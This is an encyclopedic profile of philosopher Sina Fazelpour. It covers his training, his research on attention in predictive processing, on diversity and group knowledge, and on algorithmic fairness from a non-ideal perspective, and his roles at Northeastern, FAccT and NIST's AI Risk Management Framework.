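# Sina Fazelpour: career and work in the philosophy of science and AI ethics

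## How did Sina Fazelpour move from engineering to philosophy, and what did he study first?

Sina Fazelpour is a philosopher of science and AI ethicist at Northeastern University in Boston, where he holds a joint appointment in philosophy and computer science. He studies how groups of people make good decisions, and how those decisions change when algorithms and AI systems are involved. In Northeastern's *Faculty Spotlight*, he explained that good decisions are accurate and reliable, but also fair, just and inclusive. His work matters to debates on AI because engineers now try to measure fairness and diversity, and he argues that nobody can measure them without first being clear about what they are.

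Fazelpour trained as an engineer. According to Northeastern University's profile, *Sina Fazelpour*, he first studied electrical and biomedical engineering at McMaster University, then moved to the University of Toronto for a master's in medical biophysics, which he finished in 2010. During the master's he worked as a researcher in diagnostic imaging at SickKids, a Toronto hospital, according to his biography for a podcast, On Wisdom's *Sina Fazelpour*. He then completed a second bachelor's degree, in philosophy, at Toronto in 2013. He earned his doctorate in philosophy at the University of British Columbia (UBC), where Christopher Mole and Evan Thompson advised him. A directory of philosophers, PhilPeople's *University of British Columbia Department of Philosophy*, dates the doctorate to 2019. He then became a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University, where he began working on algorithmic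 fairness.

Fazelpour grew up in Iran, where, he told Northeastern University, people prize careers in engineering and medicine and few go into philosophy. He read books on the history of philosophy and the philosophy of science throughout his engineering degree, but at the time he never considered studying the subject formally. In the abstract of *Engineering as activism*, a talk at a Toronto engineering conference, Fazelpour (2022) attributed the change to unspecified "personal and social events" and to his interest in two sets of questions. He wanted to know how to model the world and design technology that works in it, and how to make diverse societies just. His early papers on the mind mostly concern the first set of questions, and he turned to the second in his work on diversity.

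### Attention and the predictive brain

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. Higher levels of the brain's model predict large, slow-changing things, such as which object is in view, and lower levels predict its shapes and textures. Only the mismatch between prediction and input, the prediction error, travels back up, and the brain revises its predictions until little error remains.

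But some errors are just noise, so the brain also has to estimate how reliable each error is likely to be. A shape glimpsed at dusk, for example, deserves less trust than one seen at noon. Theorists express this reliability as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the signal, and multiply each error by its precision. An error of 4 counts as 2 when the variance is 2, and as only 0.5 when the variance is 8. On this theory, attention is the weighting of errors by their expected precision. A loud bang grabs attention because large, abrupt errors are usually precise. An arrow on a screen directs attention to a corner because the viewer has learned that something reliably appears where arrows point.

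Many supporters of predictive processing want it to explain all of mental life, including action and desire, without separate mechanisms for costs and rewards. Fazelpour and his co-authors found it attractive as an account of perception but criticized this larger ambition.

In *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention* (2015), Fazelpour and Madeleine Ransom, a fellow doctoral student at UBC, challenged the theory with cases that included a search for lost keys. The searcher does not know where the keys are, so no location has a high expected precision. Perhaps the brain instead gives more weight to errors relative to the hypothesis "this item is my keyset". But then everything in the room except the keys would produce a large error and should attract attention. The opposite hypothesis, "this item is not my keyset", would avoid this problem, but Ransom and Fazelpour thought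 it ad hoc because the brain would need to use negation in every such search.

Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher and one of the theory's main defenders, replied in a comment on the paper that the weights must sum to one, so increasing the gain on key-like features reduces it on everything else. The lamp's error is therefore already weakened when it arrives. He also argued that the distractors' remaining pull supports the theory, because it would explain why finding Waldo in a *Where's Waldo?* book is so hard. This seems a fair answer, provided the brain keeps its errors sorted by feature and can weaken the lamp's without weakening the keys'.

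Voluntary attention is harder for the theory to explain. A person can turn her attention to the nail of her little finger on a whim. In *Attention in the predictive mind*, Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2016) accepted that doing so sharpens the signal from the nail. But they argued that the expected gain in precision would be the same if she attended to her thumb or the wallpaper, so it cannot explain why she picks the nail. Clark (2017), in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, replied that they had traced voluntary attention to unanalysed desire, when it comes from changing sets of beliefs. The dispute then depends on whether wanting to look at something is a kind of belief. Defenders of the theory hold that it is. They treat a desire to drink water as a prediction that one is drinking it, which one makes true by drinking.

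The same question underlies the longest example in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2020). Someone regularly walks past a house where a Doberman once rushed the fence. In the 2015 version, the dog is out only one time in twenty, yet the walker checks the yard every time. No noise draws her eye, and the fence is a poor sign that the dog is present, so the expected precision is low. She looks because a second fright would be so unpleasant. Psychologists call this affect-biased attention, which means attending to things because they are associated with reward or punishment.

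Rewards raise the same difficulty. If a button pays out on 1 per cent of presses, low expected precision should make people's attention drift. But if the prize were $1,000, they would plausibly concentrate, since each press would be worth $10 on average. A prize that large raises expected utility, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its value, without making the button more reliable. Ransom and colleagues argued that attention follows expected utility as well as precision.

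Hohwy also had a reply to the dog example. If the walker knew for certain that the dog came out every twentieth day, she would have no reason to look on the other nineteen. She watches because its movements are uncertain, and the higher levels of the brain's model keep track of that uncertainty. This explains some of the watching, but not why she would attend less to a garden sprinkler that came on just as erratically. To explain that difference, Hohwy needs his further claim that preferences are themselves expectations about which states will keep error low in the long run. Ransom and colleagues rejected the general strategy of recasting an outcome's value as its prior probability. They argued that the strategy causes no problems when valuable outcomes are also likely, but fails when value and probability differ, as they do with a dog that is seldom there.

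They seem to have the stronger argument in this case, though experiments have yet to settle it. Many studies have found that emotionally charged stimuli capture attention even when they are neither conspicuous nor relevant to the task, but Ransom and colleagues acknowledged that this research had not directly addressed precision expectations. They also admitted that their alternative, Bayesian decision theory with explicit costs and benefits, still lacked working models of the effect. Fazelpour and Ransom later sounded less sure about the lost keys, proposing in *The Many Faces of Attention* only that the theory "may not be able" to account for such searches.

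### Which alternative to imagine

In *Norms in Counterfactual Selection* (2021), which Fazelpour wrote alone, usefulness also governs which alternatives people consider. When something goes wrong, people imagine how it might have gone otherwise, but they consider only a few of the endless alternatives. Suppose a cook leaves a pan of oil on the stove to answer the phone and comes back to a fire. There would have been no fire if the phone had not rung, the kitchen had contained no oxygen, or the cook had turned off the burner first. All three claims are true, but most people would think of the burner.

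Fazelpour proposed to understand such choices by asking what imagining alternatives is for. He argued that one important function is to find a corrective policy, a rule that will prevent similar outcomes in future. The cook can easily follow the rule "Turn off the burner before leaving the room", and it works for doorbells as well as phones. Rules about the phone or the oxygen would not be practical, because nobody can control when a phone rings and the cook needs oxygen to breathe.

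The account is decision-theoretic because it judges the choice of an alternative by its consequences, but it is qualitative. Fazelpour contrasted it with the method of two prominent psychological accounts. It also gives a standard for criticising how people imagine alternatives. A cook who dwells on the phone call is imagining badly if the aim is to avoid the next fire. The standard does not apply if the aim is consolation, and Fazelpour claimed to analyse only one function of such imagining among others. He thought the analysis was also useful for history and policy analysis, where much depends on which might-have-beens a writer takes seriously.

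### Diversity and what groups know

At UBC, Fazelpour was also a graduate research fellow at the W. Maurice Young Centre for Applied Ethics. He worked there with the philosopher Daniel Steel on diversity in groups, and later applied this research to the development of AI.

In *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) began by examining what "diverse" means. They asked whether the word applied to the crowd at Vancouver's 2017 Vaisakhi festival, some 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs. On an egalitarian concept, a group is diverse when its members are spread evenly over the categories, so the crowd's diversity is close to the minimum. A representative concept compares the group with a reference population, so the crowd counts as diverse if the sects of Sikhism attended in proportion to their numbers in North America. A normic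 concept measures departure from whatever a society treats as the default, so an almost entirely Sikh crowd is very diverse in majority-Christian Canada.

These concepts can favor quite different groups. If a hospital with 80 nurses and 20 doctors chooses a committee of ten, the most diverse committee has five of each on the egalitarian concept, and eight nurses and two doctors on the representative one. On a normic concept that takes nurses as the default, it has ten doctors. So an experiment in which evenly mixed teams do well is not direct evidence that a committee should mirror the public. Steel and colleagues stressed that the choice of concept is also partly ethical, because each concept tends to go with different reasons for valuing diversity.

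Diversity might improve a group's epistemic performance, meaning how well it handles knowledge and evidence and how good its beliefs are. The usual explanation is that people from different backgrounds bring different cognitive resources: beliefs, methods, experience and ways of solving problems. On this view, demographic diversity, such as a mix of genders or ethnicities, helps only when it brings different resources relevant to the task, and it can hurt by weakening trust and communication.

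Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2019), in *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, drew attention to another route, information elaboration, which is the sharing, questioning and combining of what different members of a group know. They divided it into communication, integration (each member works out what the new information implies, given what they already know) and iteration, in which the group repeats the process with the results. In their example, a team is improving software that reads websites aloud. A member with a visual impairment describes a difficulty the others have never met, a technical expert works out a redesign that would avoid it, and the group then considers the redesign. The process breaks down if the first speaker keeps quiet to avoid offending the software's designer, or if nobody thinks through what she has said.

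Visible diversity might make such breakdowns rarer. People who expect different views may prepare more carefully and pay more attention to dissent, while people among others like themselves may trust one another too readily or feel that they ought to agree. In an experiment by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) that fits this idea, three members of one fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery before a newcomer joined them. Groups named the right culprit more often when the newcomer was an outsider, although they felt less confident and thought the discussion had gone less well.

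Steel and colleagues reported that reviews of the research usually find a small benefit from diversity in task-related knowledge, but mixed, negligible or slightly negative effects from demographic diversity. Demographic diversity may still have a benefit that conflict and mistrust cancel out, but these findings do not establish one.

In *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* (2022), Fazelpour and Steel used an agent-based simulation to isolate the mechanism. This is a computer model that shows what patterns result when many simple simulated individuals interact. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Each agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one that succeeds with probability 0.5 and one that succeeds with probability 0.501. In every round, an agent tries its preferred option 1,000 times, then updates its estimates using its own results and its neighbours'. The group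 succeeds if everyone correctly believes that the second option is better after 3,000 rounds. They ran the simulation 10,000 times.

They split the agents into two groups that differed only in their labels, with starting beliefs assigned at random. Agents discounted evidence from the other group by a trust factor, *w*. At *w* = 1 they trusted outsiders completely, and at *w* = 0.1 an outsider's results counted for a tenth as much. When every agent could communicate with every other, near-total distrust (*w* = 0.005) gave the worst results. Surprisingly, complete trust gave the second worst, behind the intermediate levels. In a fully connected, fully trusting group, an unlucky run of results reaches everyone at once and can make them all drop the better option. A little distrust keeps some agents exploring it. This benefit was greatest when the two groups were the same size, and it nearly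 disappeared in sparser networks, where misleading results spread slowly anyway.

A second simulation dealt with pressure to conform. Here an agent's utility for an option mixes its own estimate *p* with the option's popularity among its own kind:

*u* = (1 − κ) × *p* + κ × (in-group members who chose the option ÷ everyone in the community)

The payoffs are now 0.5 and 0.51, and κ is the strength of the urge to conform. Suppose κ is 0.0125 and one of ten agents estimates both payoffs correctly, while the other nine have just chosen the worse option. In a homogeneous group, the worse option scores 0.505 for this agent and the better one 0.5049, so the agent chooses the worse one. If five of the ten belong to another group, only the four others in the agent's own group exert any pressure. The worse option's score falls to 0.4988, and the agent chooses the better one. Over whole runs, mixed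 groups did better than homogeneous ones when κ was small. When κ was larger, they did worse because the two groups tended to settle on different options.

The result counters the claim that demographic diversity can help only by bringing in different cognitive resources, since the agents had no such differences and diversity still helped under some conditions. It is much weaker as practical advice. The model leaves out status, power and the possibility that members whom others distrust will leave, and Fazelpour and Steel warned managers against reading the result as a reason to sow distrust. Diversity is also not the only way to get the benefit. Zollman had found a similar one with agents who are slow to change their minds, so the underlying lesson may be that groups facing hard problems should not agree too fast.

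In the model, discounting outsiders is unjustified because they are as competent as anyone else. Steel and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that some epistemic benefits of diversity may depend on injustices such as stereotyping or discounting what outsiders say, in which case the epistemic and justice-based arguments for diversity can diverge. Uwe Peters, in *Hidden figures* (2021), agreed that philosophers had overlooked information elaboration as a route to these benefits, and examined the claim about injustice more closely. Fazelpour then studied how mixed groups form. With Hannah Rubin, in *Diversity and homophily in social networks* (2022), he built a simulation in which agents tend to associate with others who share their identity or opinions, so the same preferences that shape trust also shape who talks to whom.

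## What did he argue about algorithmic fairness at Carnegie Mellon?

Fazelpour went to Carnegie Mellon on a postdoctoral fellowship from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. He worked in the philosophy department, with a secondary affiliation in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. The University of British Columbia's *Sina Fazelpour offered SSHRC postdoc* (2019) announced that he would work with David Danks on the potential harms of algorithmic decisions and ways to reduce them.

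Danks, who then headed the department, works across philosophy, cognitive science and machine learning. He has developed algorithms that search data for causes, and he studies the ethics of AI in fields such as transport and health care, according to the Davis Institute for AI's *David Danks*. He has since moved to the University of Virginia, where much of his research concerns bias in data and models, according to The Cavalier Daily (2026). Fazelpour's other main collaborator, Zachary Lipton, is a computer scientist who works on machine learning methods and their uses in health care and language processing, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Lipton*.

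### Fairness metrics as ideal theory

Banks, employers and courts use algorithms to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. Researchers who worried that such systems treat some groups unfairly proposed fairness metrics, formulas that measure how far a system departs from some equality between groups. One of the simplest is demographic parity, which requires groups to receive favourable decisions at equal rates. If a university admits 30 per cent of its male applicants and 20 per cent of its female applicants, it misses demographic parity by ten percentage points. Engineers can then adjust the system until the gap closes.

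In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Fazelpour and Lipton argued that this procedure repeats, on a small scale, a method that political philosophers had already criticized. This method, ideal theory, describes a perfectly just world and judges the actual one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theory starts from actual injustices, their causes and who is responsible for correcting them. Fazelpour and Lipton took much of this contrast from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's book *The Imperative of Integration* (2010). One of Anderson's examples is race-blind policy. Perhaps nobody in a perfectly just society would take race into account. Someone who wants only to close the gap between that society and ours might conclude that universities should ignore race today, which would end affirmative action and leave the effects of past discrimination in place.

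Work on fairness metrics proceeds similarly. Researchers start with an ideal, for example that a person's sex should make no difference to a decision. They turn the ideal into a formula, then look for the most accurate algorithm that satisfies it. Even writing the formula involves a choice, because "make no difference" could mean that sex and the decision are statistically independent, or that sex has no causal effect on the decision. The two formulas can give different results for the same case. The researchers also don't have to find out why the gap exists or what will happen once people use the corrected system.

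### What the metrics miss

Fazelpour and Lipton expected fairness metrics to inherit the problems of ideal theory. The first is that an ideal can hide injustices that the people who devised it did not think of. For example, if a judge denies parole to every defendant without considering the details of any case, the decisions satisfy a parity metric because all groups are treated equally, yet the defendants have not received the hearing they were due. Philosophers call this a non-comparative injustice because it does not depend on how anyone else fares. Metrics also compare only the groups that someone has thought to list. An employer who gives lower ratings to short or heavy workers for no good reason could still pass every fairness test for race and sex.

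A defender of the metrics could reply that fairness is comparative by nature, and that the judge wrongs the defendants in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats this as a dispute about terminology and discusses both kinds of complaint. The reply defends the metrics, but not companies that use them to certify their systems as fair. Fazelpour and Lipton cited the hiring platform Pymetrics, which advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone.

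Metrics can also distort the injustices they do detect, because they treat gaps of the same size alike. In American higher education, demographic parity fails both between white and Asian students and between white and Black students. Fazelpour and Lipton pointed out that the first gap, which appears to favour Asian students, arose despite a history of discrimination against them, while the second arose because of discrimination against Black students. A university that knew only the numbers might try to correct both in the same way.

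This leads to the second trouble, misguided remedies. Fazelpour and Lipton's main example is a set of methods that try to achieve demographic parity while staying blind to sex. The system may use applicants' sex during training, but not when deciding whom to admit. To admit more women, it therefore has to favour applicants whose other characteristics are more common among women. In graduate admissions for computer science, this means favouring people who apply to study human–computer interaction, which relatively many women choose, over people who apply to study machine learning. A woman applying in machine learning is then at a disadvantage because most applicants in her field are men. The method penalizes women in the fields that have the fewest of them, and encourages future applicants to avoid those fields.

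This example comes from a rather artificial experiment in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017), which used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large American university. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. When they applied a blind method to the altered records, it changed 43 decisions on new applicants from "admit" to "reject". Five of the 43 were women, and all five resembled male applicants in their other characteristics.

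Lipton and colleagues also tested a more direct remedy: setting a separate cut-off score for each sex and admitting the highest-rated applicants in each. Before any correction, the system admitted women at 71.4 per cent of the rate for men. The blind method raised this to 77.6 per cent and could go no higher. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3 per cent with the same accuracy, and nearly 100 per cent if the university accepted a further accuracy loss of less than 1 per cent. They also preserve the ranking within each sex, and engineers can set them so that no woman loses a place. Engineers had turned to blind methods because American law restricts the explicit use of sex in such decisions.

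The admissions case is a stronger argument against pursuing demographic parity blindly than against pursuing it at all. It shows that demographic parity is not enough to tell a good remedy from a bad one, because two systems could admit women at the same rate while only one of them penalized women in machine learning.

The third problem is that fairness metrics don't show who should act. Suppose an employer hires fewer people from one group because bad schools left many of its members less prepared. The employer did not cause this gap, and measuring it doesn't establish whether the employer should make up for the schools' failures. Ideal theory is little help here because it often assumes that nearly everyone does what justice demands. Fazelpour and Lipton wanted decision-makers to study how a disparity arose, work out who has a duty to change its causes, and consider how a remedy would affect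 the wider system over time.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used a simple identity to explain how they could be:

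FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool rates as low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders the tool rates as high risk.

Suppose the tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool rates 400 of them high-risk. Those 400 are 80 per cent of all the high-risk ratings, so the tool also gives that rating to 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.20. In the second group the base rate is 0.2. The tool rates 160 of the 200 reoffenders high-risk, along with 40 of the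 other 800 people, a false positive rate of 0.05. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second, although a high-risk rating is equally reliable in both.

In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, any tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates of some kind. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the ratings equally reliable, would require the tool to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

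Fazelpour and Lipton argue that such impossibility results show that no single decision-maker can remove every disparity at once by changing predictions, not that fairness itself is impossible, as people sometimes conclude. The metrics depend on people's characteristics, their group, what they actually do and what the algorithm predicts. A decision-maker controls only the predictions, while the rest is the product of a long and often unjust history. The results also expose a gap in the ideal approach. If moving closer to the ideal in one respect means moving away from it in another, the ideal does not settle which disparity matters most.

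This reading is persuasive for criminal justice, but the same conflict can arise without injustice. Young drivers have more accidents than middle-aged ones, and an insurer predicting accidents would face it even if the difference had an innocent cause. We have to look at the history of unequal base rates to know whether they reflect an injustice. Chouldechova also cautioned that the base rates may be wrong, because the data include only crimes that came to light. She cited national figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than another, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent may come from policing.

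### When only some employers comply

Fazelpour next studied what happens when only some decision-makers meet fairness requirements, which philosophers call partial compliance. Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) built an agent-based simulation of a job market with 50 employers in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*. In each round, 1,250 new applicants arrive and every employer hires ten people. Each applicant has a perceived-skill score, which averages 0 in the advantaged group A and −0.3 in the disadvantaged group B. Anyone who has not found a job after ten rounds leaves the market.

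Non-compliant employers hire the ten applicants with the highest scores. Compliant employers follow one of two versions of demographic parity. Under the global policy, group B's share of their hires matches its share of the whole population. Under the local policy, it matches group B's share of that employer's applicants. If B makes up 25 per cent of the population but 15 per cent of an employer's applicants, the global target is 25 per cent and the local target is 15 per cent.

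With no compliant employers, members of group B found jobs at about 75 per cent of the rate of group A. Dai and colleagues measured how much of this gap closed as more employers complied. When applicants chose employers at random, the benefit was proportional, so 40 per cent compliance closed 40 per cent of the gap. But people have reason to apply where their chances are best. When members of B even slightly preferred compliant employers and members of A preferred the others, the global policy always gave less than a proportional benefit. Non-compliant employers received fewer applications from B and hired even fewer of its members than before, which offset some of the gains at compliant employers.

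The results were more extreme in a version where each group shifted its applications after every round towards the type of employer that had accepted more of its members.

| Policy of compliant employers | Group B is 25% of the population | Group B is 50% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The first 80% of employers to comply close about half the gap | The first 80% have no effect |
| Local | The first 20% have almost no effect, but the gap is gone at about 30% | Almost no effect up to 40%, but the gap is gone at about 50% |

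The local policy works so suddenly because it lets compliant employers give all their jobs to members of B if only members of B apply. Since all employers hire the same number of people, a quarter of them can provide a quarter of all jobs, which is all that a group making up 25 per cent of the population needs for parity.

Under the local policy, the market as a whole could reach parity while individual workplaces were segregated, because non-compliant employers ended up with no applications from group B. This defeats a common purpose of affirmative action, bringing people from different groups together. It also conflicts with the representative concept of diversity from Fazelpour's work with Steel, if one applies that concept to each workplace.

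The global policy makes individual employers harder to audit, because applicants keep moving until each group's chance of acceptance is the same at both types of employer. An auditor who compares acceptance rates might conclude that compliant and non-compliant employers behave alike, even though the compliant ones hire far more people from group B. To judge one employer, the auditor would also need to know what the others are doing.

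Dai and colleagues warned that their model was not meant to depict the labour market realistically or prescribe policies. They did not endorse demographic parity, but chose it because employers already use it. Real applicants apply to several employers at once and seldom know how each has treated people like them, so the exact tipping points mean little outside the model. More generally, a regulator who sees 80 per cent of employers complying voluntarily should not assume that 80 per cent of the work is done.

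### Bias and justice over time

In their overview *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) defined bias neutrally, as a systematic deviation from some standard, which may be statistical, legal or moral. An algorithm can therefore be unbiased by one standard and biased by another. They traced bias through every stage of a system's life, using the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. If minority students face extra obstacles in their first year, a prediction based on first-year grades will count against them in admissions. The same prediction may help them if the university uses it to decide who gets extra support. Removing race from the data seldom solves the problem, because other information, such as a home postcode, often reveals a student's race.

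Fazelpour and Danks did not want to abandon algorithms. They noted that even a biased algorithm can be better than the human practice it replaces, and that algorithms can help reveal biases people had overlooked.

In a paper published the following year, *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks argued that people should morally assess the whole course of events that a policy sets in motion, which they called its trajectory. They discussed a model of lending in which a bank satisfies a fairness metric by lending more to a disadvantaged group. If many of the new borrowers default, their credit scores fall and they find it harder to borrow next time. The policy can help the group, harm it or make no difference, depending on the numbers, and data from before the policy began are not enough to tell which.

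They proposed judging a trajectory partly by how quickly it brings improvement and whom it harms along the way. It should also be robust, so a hiring policy that works reasonably well when some employers ignore it may be better than one that achieves perfect fairness only if every employer follows it. Since any forecast depends on what its makers choose to include, people with different perspectives should help build it. Over the longer term, some of the conflicts between metrics may be temporary. In another model they cited, a policy that temporarily takes group membership into account leads to a labour market that can later stay fair without the policy.

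The political theorist Jon Elster had concluded instead that, because forecasting is difficult, institutions should remove known sources of bad judgement from their procedures and then accept the results. Fazelpour and colleagues objected that this still relies on a view about outcomes, because a prejudice or a mental shortcut counts as a defect only if it tends to produce bad decisions. But their own proposal is harder to apply. They offered no general rule for weighing harm to people now against benefits to others later, and said that any answer would have to address what each generation is entitled to.

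### Can fairness metrics be defended?

Fazelpour and Lipton granted that many metrics are "useful diagnostics" that can alert people to a disparity worth investigating, but they objected to treating a metric as the definition of fairness and then optimizing for it. Later work suggests that even this is sometimes reasonable. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulation of college admissions in which past bias has affected the records of who was a suitable student. Most corrections rely on those records and so risk repeating the bias. Demographic parity was the only correction in the comparison that did not. This is a reason to enforce a metric, but a college would first have to know that its records were biased, which is the sort of causal knowledge Fazelpour and Lipton asked for.

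In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, the philosophers Lazar and Stone (2023) defended a narrower role for engineers. They argued that predictive models must meet their own standards of justice, apart from the justice of the decisions made with them, and rejected the view that people should build just societies and forget about just algorithms. In their view, these standards need not be abstract or idealized, and meeting them is the proper responsibility of the engineers who build the models. They also thought that engineers should be wary of trying to implement a just society by technical means. Their position partly answers the question of who must act. It is also a useful check on the non-ideal approach, which could otherwise make a small software team responsible for correcting past injustices in American schooling.

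Another, more basic defence of ideal theory is that nobody can recognize an injustice without some idea of what justice would be. Fazelpour and Lipton accepted that ideals have a role but, following Anderson, treated them as hypotheses about how to solve a problem, which people should revise if they fail in practice. But their approach begins with "reasonable complaints", and people need some standard to decide which complaints are reasonable. An applicant who loses a place through affirmative action and one who loses a place through discrimination may both feel wronged. Studying the causes of their situations helps to distinguish the two cases, but deciding whose complaint is reasonable still requires a moral principle.

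The computer scientist Narayanan has since gone further than Fazelpour. In *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?* (2026), he argued that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair is misguided, because their statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people. He also thought discrimination was too narrow a concept to capture the harms of algorithmic decisions, and wanted researchers to examine the organizations and politics around those decisions. Fazelpour and Lipton had called for something similar in 2020, but they still saw some value in measuring disparities. The admissions case supports measuring them, since Lipton and colleagues discovered the harm to the five women by checking whose decisions had changed.

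## What has he done at Northeastern and in public bodies?

Fazelpour joined Northeastern in 2021, in a post shared between its college of social sciences and humanities and its college of computer sciences. He told Northeastern that many universities talk about being interdisciplinary but lack the structures to sustain such work, and that his research does not fit neatly into either field. Northeastern still listed him as an assistant professor in mid-2026.

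He also co-founded a summer institute called Intelligence, Data, Ethics and Society (IDEAS), which began as a week-long pilot with the University of California San Diego. It encourages undergraduates from underrepresented backgrounds to work with specialists in data science, law, philosophy and computer science. *Northeastern University's Sina Fazelpour's IDEAS Program* describes it as an interdisciplinary approach to training in AI ethics. Fazelpour wants students to learn when to ask others for help, which he called "a good sign of being smart".

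### Fellowships and conference work

Fazelpour was the fellow attached to a World Economic Forum council on data policy in 2020–21. In 2022 he joined the first group of early-career fellows in AI2050, a research programme that Schmidt Sciences funds. His project concerns organizations in which AI tools assist human experts. He proposed a framework for building practical and ethical values into these teams while using the different strengths of people and machines.

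He had already begun work on this subject with Danks and Lipton, his collaborators at Carnegie Mellon. In 2021 the three won $63,000 from Amazon, plus $40,000 in credits for its computing services, to study decisions that people and AI make together. With Riccardo Fogliato and Shantanu Gupta, they also ran an online experiment, reported in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022). They found little sign that people defer more to a tool that has tended to agree with them. Agreement did make participants more confident, but only when they never learned whether their predictions had come true.

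In 2025 Fazelpour was one of the programme chairs of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The chairs organized the review of 812 papers by almost 700 reviewers, and accepted 218. FAccT (2025) explained that the chairs followed the reviewers' consensus where there was one. For the 150 papers without a clear consensus, at least one chair read the reviews, replies and discussion closely, and other chairs joined in if the decision was still unclear. The chairs also gave authors six days to answer their reviewers, up from 48 hours the year before.

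### The AI Risk Management Framework

Fazelpour's main government role was at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that develops technical standards, where he was a visiting AI fellow from 2022 to 2025. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which hosted his 2023 talk on using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, he worked in the agency's Office of Emerging Technology and its programme on trustworthy and responsible AI. By his own account, he contributed to the framework and to its playbook, an online companion that suggests practical steps. NIST also drew on three workshops and public comments on two drafts, so his contribution does not show that any particular idea in the framework was his.

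*NIST's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) (2023)* is voluntary and applies to any industry. It asks organizations to do four things, which it calls Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Consider a hospital that wants to buy a tool for predicting which patients need extra care:

- **Govern:** The hospital decides who is responsible for the tool, how much risk it will accept and how staff can raise concerns. This work continues throughout the other three.
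- **Map:** It establishes what the tool is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. It then makes a first decision about whether to use the tool at all.
- **Measure:** It tests the tool under conditions like those on its own wards, checking safety, privacy and fairness as well as accuracy. It also records any risks it cannot measure.
- **Manage:** It decides which risks to deal with first, plans for failures and makes sure that someone can switch the tool off.

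The framework lets each organization decide how much risk is acceptable, although it advises safely stopping development or use when the risk is unacceptable. A careless company could therefore accept a high level of risk and still follow every step. In 2023, NIST also left it to future evaluations to test whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

Some of its advice resembles Fazelpour's research. It warns that a system may still be unfair after engineers have reduced its harmful biases, for instance if disabled people cannot use it. It also recommends diverse teams, on the grounds that they discuss their assumptions more openly and so notice more problems. Such discussion is close to the information elaboration that he and Steel had studied.

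That part of the framework is now under political pressure. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change, according to *NIST's Executive Summary*, which says a revision is in progress. One of the framework's categories is explicitly about workforce diversity. NIST could drop that label and still advise companies to consult people with different experience, since the reasons for doing so include finding risks as well as equality.

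### When is a trade-off real?

According to the framework, aims such as privacy, accuracy and fairness can conflict, and measurement can show how large a trade-off is but not what to do about it. In his paper *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour examines the earlier question of whether a trade-off between two measured properties of a model is a trade-off between the values those properties are supposed to represent. The paper is forthcoming in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, according to *PhilPeople's Department of Philosophy and Religion*.

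Engineers often find that making a model satisfy a fairness metric lowers its accuracy. Fazelpour argued that this does not show that society must give up some accuracy to get fairness, because the measurements may not capture what matters, the model is only one part of a larger system, and its effects change over time.

To illustrate the first reason, suppose the hospital has 500 patients in group A and 500 in group B, and 100 in each group need extra care. Its records show all 100 in group A but only 50 in group B, whose members see doctors less often. A model that reproduces the records perfectly selects 100 patients from A and 50 from B. The hospital then requires equal selection rates, so a second model selects another 50 patients from B. Compared with the records, all 50 count as mistakes, so measured accuracy falls from 100 to 95 per cent.

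But if those 50 are the patients whose needs went unrecorded, the second model classifies every patient correctly. The first model missed those 50, so its true accuracy was 95 per cent. The hospital has made its decisions both fairer and more accurate, although its own figures show a loss of accuracy.

This result depends on finding the right patients. If the second model chose the extra 50 at random from the 450 people in group B with no recorded need, it would find only five or six of those who needed care. It would miss about 44 and select about 44 who did not need it, so true accuracy would fall to roughly 91 per cent. The hospital therefore has to know how its records went wrong before it can tell whether the trade-off is real. Fazelpour and Lipton had argued that fairness metrics require the same kind of causal knowledge.

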